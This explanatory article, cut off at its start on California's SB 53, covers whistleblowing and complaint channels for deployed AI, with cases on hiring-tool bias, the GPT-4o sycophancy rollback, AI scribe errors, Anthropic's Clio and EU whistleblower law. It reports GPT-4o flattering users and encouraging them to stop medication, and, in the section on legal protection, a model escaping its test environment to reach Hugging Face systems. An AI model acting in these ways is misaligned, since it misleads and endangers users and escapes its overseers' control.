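# Whistleblowing and external complaint channels for deployed AI systems

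## Reporting channels and the terms used to describe them

Whistleblowing and external complaint channels let people outside a company's monitoring team, or insiders who bypass that team, report that a deployed AI system breaks the law, breaks its developer's own rules or harms someone. They include confidential lines for employees, complaints to regulators, web forms for researchers, and notices from businesses to the developers whose systems they use. Developers also check their own systems, but those checks cover only what the company thought to look for, and a company may have reasons not to act on what it finds.

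### A disparity in a hiring tool

pymetrics, a firm that employers hired to screen job applicants, supplies a well-documented case. Applicants played a set of short online games. For each client the firm trained a machine-learning model on the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees, and the model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The firm aimed to remove bias from every model, and its researchers published an analysis that found no disparity large enough to draw scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022 and redid the calculation job by job. Of the positions they could test, 10.62% showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

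Adverse impact here follows the test used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant, which requires a z-score of at least 1.96. Across all employers, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pooling lets jobs where a group does well offset jobs where it does badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a plain-language account by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance. The job-by-job count probably understates the problem, because about 60% of applicants gave no race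 and the researchers had to leave out positions where too few did.

A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone broke the law. It is still a *deviation* because it departs from what pymetrics set out to achieve. A deviation is behaviour of a deployed system, or conduct of its operator, that departs from the law, a published policy, a claim about the system or its stated purpose.

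Several people could have noticed a problem. A pymetrics employee with access to the scores could have run the job-by-job comparison. A recruiter, the tool's everyday user, saw the recommendations for a handful of vacancies. The employer, as the business customer, could have compared rates across its own positions (about 11 on average) if it had demographic data. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect that data. The applicant played the games but never operated the model, and would normally have learned only that the application had failed. The outside researchers saw the most because pymetrics gave them the data under an agreement that did not let it edit or veto their findings.

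Suppose a hiring model recommends 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.75. A rejected Black applicant can infer almost nothing about discrimination from the rejection, because the model also rejects 40% of white applicants. Even the employer may be unable to tell whether the gap is due to chance. With 40 Black applicants and 400 white applicants, the z-score is about 1.8, below the threshold for statistical significance, while with 100 and 1,000 it is about 2.9. A complaint form that required proof of discrimination would therefore exclude nearly all applicants, even though they have the most reason to complain.

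### Terms for people, problems and events

*Internal monitoring* means the checks that a developer or operator runs on its own system, such as logs, automated classifiers, usage metrics and staff review. The pooled analysis at pymetrics is an example. A *whistleblower* is someone who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it, inside the organisation or outside. A *complaint* is a request for a company or authority to act, made by an affected person or someone acting for them. A data scientist at the vendor who took the job-by-job figures to the EEOC would be a whistleblower, and a rejected applicant who wrote to the same agency would be a complainant.

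The distinction matters legally because whistleblower laws exist to prevent *retaliation*, which means dismissal, demotion, legal threats or other punishment for reporting. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that these laws generally protect employees and that many cover only reports of law-breaking. An employee who reveals that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy may have exposed a serious danger even though the company broke no law. This is a good reason to define deviation more broadly than illegality.

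*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve reporting systems, introduces a shared one, and offers a usable vocabulary for the technical side. Its broadest term is *flaw*, a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not be intentional or have caused harm. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. The FLARE-AI form includes a question to separate the two, which is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

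A hiring model that scores one group of applicants too low has a flaw as soon as its developer finishes it. The flaw is a hazard until an employer starts using the model, and an incident has occurred once the employer rejects applicants because of their scores. A typical vulnerability would be a prompt that makes a chatbot give instructions it is supposed to refuse. These terms matter to people filing reports because many channels accept only some of these categories, and a report about unfair hiring may not be acted on if it goes to an inbox meant for security bugs.

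The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, adds a narrower category. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive copy of the law, gives the definition of a *serious incident*: an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
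- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights

Because of the fundamental-rights item, a discriminatory hiring system could qualify even without physically injuring anyone. The Act also has its own terms for the companies involved. The *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* uses it professionally. In the hiring case, pymetrics would be the provider and the employers would be the deployers. A business that builds its own product on someone else's model is a *downstream provider*.

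### Who runs the channel

A *channel administrator* collects reports and also decides which ones count and what happens to them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) groups administrators by their relation to the AI system.

A first-party administrator is the organisation that operates the system, such as OpenAI collecting reports about ChatGPT. It has the fullest information because it knows when it changed a feature and can pull further data to check a report. It can also alter the system directly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, about a week after users began complaining online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. An outside body could only have requested the withdrawal. The weakness of first-party channels is that the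 company can define the scope so narrowly that it excludes awkward reports, or read the results and do nothing.

A second-party administrator is a business customer. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that collects clinicians' reports on an AI scribe, software that writes up notes from appointments. The hospital can compare the scribe's text with the clinicians' corrections. It cannot rewrite the software, but it can press the vendor for changes and tell its staff when not to rely on the tool. It can see only how the scribe performs in its own facilities, just as an employer could see only how pymetrics performed for its own vacancies.

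Third-party administrators are outside bodies such as regulators, nonprofits and public incident databases. They see little beyond the reports and cannot update the system, so they depend on leverage such as press coverage or legal action. Dai and colleagues put governments and nonprofits in this one category, which hides a large difference in power. A nonprofit can publish or sue, but a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces EU product rules, can order a company to take a system off the market.

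In the hiring case, only the vendor could have both found the pattern across employers and fixed the models, and its published analysis used pooled figures.

### The chain from noticing to reply

Whoever runs the channel, a report has to pass through the same steps:

1. Someone notices a deviation and recognises it as one.
2. That person finds a channel that accepts this kind of report.
3. They file it, with enough detail for a stranger to follow.
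4. The recipient sorts incoming reports by scope, credibility, severity and urgency (*triage*), verifies them, and analyses them together to find patterns that no single report proves (*aggregation*).
5. Someone with power over the system corrects it, restricts it or withdraws it.
6. The reporter hears what happened.

A reporting channel is useless if any step fails. The rejected applicant sees nothing to report. Others notice a problem but don't know where to report it. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes. Filing a report is also risky, since companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues describe how the threat of a ban or a lawsuit discourages people from testing systems.

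Even a report that reaches its recipient may have no effect. If it names a model but omits the version and the product through which the reporter used it, the developer may be unable to reproduce the fault. The recipient may also treat each report separately. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from the complaints taken together.

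Replying to the reporter after a correction is useful, even though the correction helps people either way, because the reporter may be best placed to tell if it did not work. People who get no reply also have little reason to report again, so failing to reply mostly harms later reporting.

Losses compound along the chain. If, hypothetically, four out of five potential reports made it through each of the first five links, only about a third would end in a correction (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Improving one link, such as the web form, may therefore change little by itself.

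### Five routes and their legal footing

| Reporter | Usual recipient | Typical content | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Management, an internal hotline, a regulator | Ignored safety rules, concealed test results | EU: Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act. US: a patchwork of federal and state laws |
| Affected people | The company, a regulator | An unfair decision, a harmful output | EU: Article 85 of the AI Act. US hiring: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act |
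| Civil society groups | A regulator, the courts, the press | A pattern across many people's cases | EU: Article 85, which covers organisations |
| Researchers | The developer, a security coordinator, a flaw database | A flaw, with steps to reproduce it | Mostly the developer's own disclosure policy |
| Business customers | The developer, an authority | A malfunction or serious incident in their own operations | Contract. EU: duties for high-risk systems, not yet in application |

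Springlex's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024) reproduces the one sentence that extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act. For everyone else, the European Commission's *Recital 170* states that any natural or legal person (including charities, trade unions and companies) with grounds to suspect an infringement should be able to complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 85, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires the authorities to take such complaints into account and handle them under procedures they set up themselves, but it does not require them to answer the complainant.

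The AI Act's timetable weakens these rights for now. ComplexDiscovery reported that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 stood. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable for high-risk systems, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A European applicant who suspects a screening tool today can complain under the Act but can cite few duties in it, and would probably do better using discrimination or data-protection law.

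### The model from medicine and aviation

Many proposals for AI channels borrow from *adverse event reporting*, in which a public body defines the events it wants reported, collects reports from companies, professionals or the public, and looks for dangers that nobody predicted. US health agencies do this for illness after vaccination. In aviation, NASA takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and crew on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so a crew member can describe a mistake without reporting it directly to the regulator. Engineers still use the archived reports long after they are filed. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) draws on them to work out what might go wrong in other flights.

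*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, discusses the scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to bring two aviation principles into the AI Act's incident reporting: separate reporting from liability, and have an independent authority investigate. These principles have limits outside aviation. Bommasani and colleagues warn in the California report that incidents are underreported even in mandatory medical schemes, and that such systems work best when the people reporting and the regulator want to remove the same risk. Pilots share the regulator's interest in safety because they are on the plane, and they are trained to recognise a near miss. An AI vendor may lose customers if it reports that its model disadvantages some applicants, and the applicants cannot see this themselves.

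## What outside reports catch that internal monitoring misses

### What a company's records contain

Internal monitoring starts with the data that reaches the company's own servers. For a chatbot, that means prompts, answers, any user ratings, and the times when each account is active. Staff choose what to look for, such as fraud, or what to measure, such as the share of users who come back the next day. Software sorts the records accordingly, staff review whatever crosses a threshold, and someone decides whether to act. The company can overlook a problem or set it aside at any of these stages.

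Internal monitoring can miss problems that are in a company's records if they fit none of the categories the company searches for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

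Other harm happens after the session ends. In March 2025 a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown". According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and listening to his parents. OpenAI's logs could contain that advice, but they could not show whether he followed it, which his mother could see at home.

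She was also reporting on a conversation she had not taken part in. Many people affected by AI systems never use them. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI scribe does not open the software, but a wrong dose in the notes could change the patient's treatment. Job applicants rejected by employers on pymetrics's advice had no "thumbs-down" button, and neither did the Australians billed by the Robodebt scheme for welfare debts they did not owe.

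Internal reviewers can also miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognize it. An AI scribe may record a relative's medical history as the patient's, or leave out the phone number that a clinic gives to everyone it refers. The doctor who was in the room knows the note is wrong, but it looks fluent and complete to a reviewer at the vendor.

Finally, a company may know about a problem but not pursue it because a fix would delay a launch, reduce usage or undo an improvement elsewhere. Telling the company what it already knows does little in that case, so a report has to add pressure by reaching a regulator or the public, or by showing that the problem is too widespread to ignore.

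### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had failed in a way the company did not measure, and the company had also overridden a warning. The longer of OpenAI's two published accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that aimed to please users by flattering them, and also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

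The problem was partly caused by how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

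OpenAI's standard tests before launch generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it, and they were also more likely to come back every day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This kind of test was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured the same user approval that had helped cause it.

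Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a launch, even though its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because users in the trial had responded well.

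The withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished on Friday.
- **Friday to Sunday:** Users complained online while OpenAI watched early usage and other internal signals, including user feedback.
- **Sunday 27 April:** OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage.
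- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Users had found the problem in different ways. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. Others posted answers that endorsed a flat earth, or complained that the model had become worse at quantitative work. Some wrote deliberately absurd or dangerous prompts to test how far the model would agree. Shen and colleagues named this kind of activity "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021. They studied cases where ordinary users noticed harmful behaviour by an algorithm, publicised it on social media and checked one another's findings. Such users draw on their own backgrounds and their knowledge of the settings where they use a system, as Dai and colleagues explain in their proposal for aggregated reporting. However, Shen and colleagues chose cases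 that were already prominent on social media, so their work is weaker evidence about problems that never get wide attention.

The same product drew approval in the trial and anger after release. One difference is that a thumbs-up applies to a single answer, and a person may enjoy one compliment, while a written complaint can describe a pattern over many answers and explain why it is dangerous. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

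OpenAI's own testers had noticed something before any member of the public could, so this case is a less clear success for outside reporting than it is often made out to be. The public complaints mainly added numbers and publicity, which meant managers could no longer overrule the testers' judgement.

### The slower response to delusions

A month earlier, in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received a burst of emails about a related problem. The senders believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

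The April rollback did little for this group. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Altman soon acknowledged that the last couple of updates, including that one, had been too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August and a further update for users in distress in October. On 27 October, about seven months after the emails, the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how common such conversations were. It also announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

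Part of the delay was technical, since OpenAI could reverse a bad update in a day but had to train a model to handle a delusion that had built up over weeks. Dai and colleagues suggest that the platforms also mattered. On Twitter, likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many people had the same complaint. The accounts of delusions appeared mostly as long personal stories on Reddit and in magazines, where each could seem like an isolated tragedy. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but it fits how OpenAI's monitoring worked, since the company had no figure of its own to compare with the stories.

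OpenAI's staff already knew about the risk. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher there, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. By the April launch, OpenAI had research on emotional reliance but had not made it part of its process for approving updates.

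Commercial pressure continued after the safety changes. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In October 2026, the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

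### Clinicians' comments on AI scribes

Public complaints about ChatGPT reached OpenAI without any formal channel. A hospital can collect reports more deliberately, from people trained to recognise errors. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors at a large US hospital system typed into Abridge's AI scribe. The data covered 50,123 patient encounters with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025.

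The doctors left written comments on 0.93% of encounters, 467 in total. The researchers removed 77 that were not about safety and used software to group the remaining 390 by meaning. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication: misspelled drug names, wrong doses, and instructions too vague for a patient who had to taper off a drug. Another 59 comments described missing or faulty records of discussions, such as the risks and benefits of surgery. In 37, the scribe had attributed statements to the wrong person or otherwise mixed people up.

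Many of these errors are hard to spot for anyone who wasn't at the appointment. A note that leaves out a discussion of surgical risks can still look complete, and an invented diagnosis can be plausible. Doctors also reported problems specific to their specialties, such as missing sleep schedules.

The comments are much less useful for estimating how often the scribe fails. Only 55 of the 470 physicians left any, and one left 151. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come from a single specialist who wrote often, so it does not show that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. The researchers tried limiting each doctor to ten comments, but the sleep group remained. A lack of comments does not show that the scribe worked well either, because a doctor may correct a note without telling anyone.

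A separate survey, with 428 responses from 279 physicians, supported the broad findings. Most of the physicians used other vendors' scribes. Some reported invented symptoms and examination findings in the notes, while others found the notes accurate and thought the scribe prevented mistakes they would have made while typing and listening at once.

A later audit suggests how much the comments may have missed. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined notes from three deployed scribes. Repeated searches produced 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. An independent clinician checked 12 of the 618 and agreed with all of them. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied identities and dates. When the researchers excluded invented identities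 and dates, the error rate was still 24.8%.

The two studies covered different products and settings, so dividing one rate by the other would not show what share of errors doctors report. Fox and colleagues also warn that error rates depend heavily on how the auditor counts. Still, if doctors comment on under 1% of encounters, a hospital would probably be badly wrong to conclude that under 1% of notes have errors. The comments are better evidence of which errors exist and which ones doctors care about than of how often errors occur.

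### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Social media offers far more material than a hospital's feedback box, though few people post there intending to file a report. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked whether such posts could have revealed the emotional use of ChatGPT earlier. They collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, from December 2022 to November 2025.

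The researchers drew their topics from the posts rather than from a preset list of harms. They used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network that represents each text through a few recurring features, and found 128 features. They dropped those that were too generic, too rare or outside their focus, which left 86, and used a language model to label every post. They then fitted a line to each topic's share of posts over time, allowing its slope to change only at the dates of twelve major model releases. To check that a change did not depend on a handful of posts, they repeated the fit on 100 random resamples and kept only changes that appeared in at least half.

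Posts about therapy or emotional support and posts about attachment to the chatbot both began to rise more steeply when OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Therapy posts rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and attachment posts rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The two kinds of posts came from largely separate groups of people, since only 446 users ever posted about both. The timing does not prove that GPT-4o caused the rise, because OpenAI released other features, such as memory, around the same time.

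The researchers also built a monitor that used only the posts available at each date, because a trend is easier to see afterwards than as it happens. The monitor compared a topic's level in new posts with its past level and raised an alert once there was strong evidence of growth beyond 5%. They set the test so that the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%, however long it ran. The monitor would have flagged therapy posts on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the sycophantic update.

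That date is the best case, because the researchers chose to monitor therapy when they already knew it had become important. A version of the monitor trained only on posts up to March 2023 never raised an alert. OpenAI had some awareness of the risk, since its August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o discussed the possibility that users would become emotionally reliant on the model. An alert would have shown that more people were writing about therapy, which many of them described as helpful, but someone would still have had to find out whether it was harming any of them.

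The study's comparison with OpenAI's usage data is stronger evidence for the value of outside reports. The company's economists had classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as related to companionship or social and emotional issues, a share they called fairly small. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts from the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that complained about the change, and at least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. The share of messages measures how often people use ChatGPT this way but not how much that use matters to them, which OpenAI seems to have misjudged when it withdrew the older model.

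But these users wanted GPT-4o back. Two months later, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. The users had been asking for the riskier model, so some outside reports are objections to safety measures.

### What monitoring finds without any reports

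Victims cannot report an AI system's role in a harm if they don't know about it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs of a non-native writer. A victim may report the fraud to the police but has no way of knowing that a chatbot helped write the messages, and so has no reason to contact OpenAI.

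Covert political campaigns are even harder for outsiders to trace to an AI system. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial government clients. They mainly targeted audiences in the United States. The operators had uploaded to ChatGPT a report on their objectives and on how to set up social media accounts that would escape detection. OpenAI had that document on its servers, but readers of the resulting comments could not have seen it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced the August 2026 ban of another group of accounts, from Russia, that promoted a supposed expert community.

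Monitoring also has an advantage with rare events, since software can search every conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. No complaint system could have produced that kind of estimate. The FTC complaint about the woman's son was one of seven the agency had received about chatbots causing or worsening delusions. The two numbers measure different things, because many of the 560,000 would have been ill without ChatGPT.

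Rare events are hard for monitoring software to flag accurately. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector caught 99 of those 100 and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Staff would have to review the flags or accept many mistakes. OpenAI also could not count these messages until it had decided to look for signs of psychosis and mania, and by then users and their families had been describing such cases for months.

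### Clio and the search for unexpected problems

If outside reports are valuable mainly because they reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, better analysis of the company's own data might replace them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system for this purpose. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it groups conversations without a list of categories chosen in advance:

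1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones together.
3. A language model gives each group a title and description.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to specific tasks.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map and look more closely at anything suspicious.

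In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations with it cost about $49. Anthropic can therefore look for unexpected patterns among all kinds of users, including satisfied users and others who would never complain.

Clio has also found abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless and within the rules, but the accounts belonged to a spam network, which Anthropic banned. Anthropic also used Clio after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections, when it expected problems but could not predict what they would be.

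Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers, comparing their results with a separate rating of how worrying each group of conversations was. The classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A user might complain about a wrongly blocked CV, but hardly anyone would report that the system had failed to block their own forbidden request.

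This is a strong reply to the argument from unmeasured failures, but it does much less to address the other blind spots. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio covers only conversations and cannot show what people do afterwards. One group of conversations it found was about dreams, consciousness and altered states, and ranged from dream symbolism to philosophy. An analyst cannot tell from such a description whether one of the people involved has stopped sleeping or stopped taking medication, which a relative can notice.

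Internal monitoring can also miss rare cases. If conversations about delusions were as uncommon as the messages in OpenAI's estimate, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten. Clio normally discards very small groups to protect privacy. Anthropic drops that rule when it searches for abuse, but Clio still sorts unusual topics poorly, so the ten conversations could end up scattered among physics, religion and mathematics. One detailed complaint can be enough to reveal a single example of extreme misuse, which Anthropic's researchers say Clio is not useful for finding.

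The privacy protections involve compromises too. Alex Tamkin, Clio's lead author, argued in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that the system lets a company see what is happening while preserving users' privacy. Anthropic audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of analysis, challenges that assurance. Unlike in the published research, a small number of authorised staff can trace the results of safety searches back to individual accounts. Some business customers are exempt from analysis because Anthropic has agreed not to retain their data, so a fault in one of their products may be visible only to the customer and the people it serves.

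Anthropic decides when to run Clio, which findings to investigate and what to publish. An outside body cannot run the same search on Claude's conversations, and a user who suspects a problem cannot request one. Tamkin and colleagues recommend using Clio alongside user surveys, qualitative studies and assessments of real-world effects.

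## Legal protection and official channels for insiders

Employees can see what a company's monitoring found and what its managers decided to do about it. They are also the people the company can most easily punish for talking. Whistleblower laws limit that power, but most protect only reports of illegal conduct.

### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 13 signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of whom signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They said broad confidentiality agreements also kept them from raising concerns with anyone except their employers.

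*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency, because the warning would have concerned a danger and not necessarily an offence. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Laws for private-sector employees generally protect only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

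Contracts can also silence insiders. A confidentiality agreement restricts the information an employee may share, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it reveals nothing secret. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI barred former employees from criticising it for the rest of their lives. Those who refused to sign the agreement could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*.

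Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign the company's exit papers and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. Quartz reported in June 2024 that he had lost it, but Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Sam Altman said the company would change its standard exit papers. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI with concerns that its agreements might still hinder whistleblowing (Cleary Gottlieb, *Whistleblowing in Focus*, 2026).

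The signatories of the open letter asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested benefits for making it.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Freedom to raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

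They accepted that staff should try the anonymous process before going public, once an adequate one existed.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers, shareholders, managers and former staff. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's law, says that protecting relatives could matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

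AIWI, which helps insiders at AI companies find legal advice, says in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that to be protected, a reporter must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time and might reveal a breach. An honest and reasonable mistake does not remove that protection.

Article 87 of the AI Act brought breaches of that Act under the Directive on 2 August 2026. Before then, insiders had protection only in certain cases that also involved fields such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). AIWI argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act was itself a product safety law. That question now matters only to people who reported before 2 August 2026.

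The Directive is more restrictive about what people may report. A report must concern EU law in one of the listed fields. A breach can include conduct that follows the wording of an EU rule while defeating its purpose, but there has to be a rule. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties therefore weakens protection for insiders too. If an employee reports today that a hiring-software vendor has no risk-management system, the duty to have one does not yet apply.

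Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an insider can report within the company or go straight to an authority. The Directive protects public disclosure only in limited cases, such as when an authority fails to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. If an employer dismisses someone after a report, it must prove that it had justified reasons unrelated to the report. National law sets the compensation.

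### The AI Office's anonymous inbox

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened its own channel for insiders in November 2025. The Commission says it is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of these models or of other AI systems the office supervises. Affected members of the public have a separate complaint tool.

The insider submits a description and any documents in any official EU language, then receives a secure inbox. Officials can use it to ask questions, and the insider can answer them without giving a name. An anonymous letter allows no such exchange, so an investigator who needs to know which version of a model failed a test has no one to ask. Pingen lists the office's deadlines:

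- confirmation of receipt within seven working days
- a decision within 14 working days on whether the office can handle the case
- feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances

Insiders thus get a promise of a reply, which Article 85 of the AI Act does not give other complainants. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the insider's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral source. It acknowledged, however, that it could not verify these protections in practice and that the office had yet to prove it could enforce the law.

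The AI Office accepts a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. It invites reports from people anywhere in the world about activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, but the Directive protects people against retaliation only if their contracts fall under EU law. A Californian employee who reported to the Office would have to rely on confidentiality, and possibly on US securities law if the information showed that the company had misled its shareholders.

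Confidentiality gives whistleblowers little protection when few people know the fact they report. Suppose only four engineers saw a test result and one of them reports it to the AI Office. If the Office then asks the company for that result, the company can narrow its suspicion to those four.

### California's SB 53

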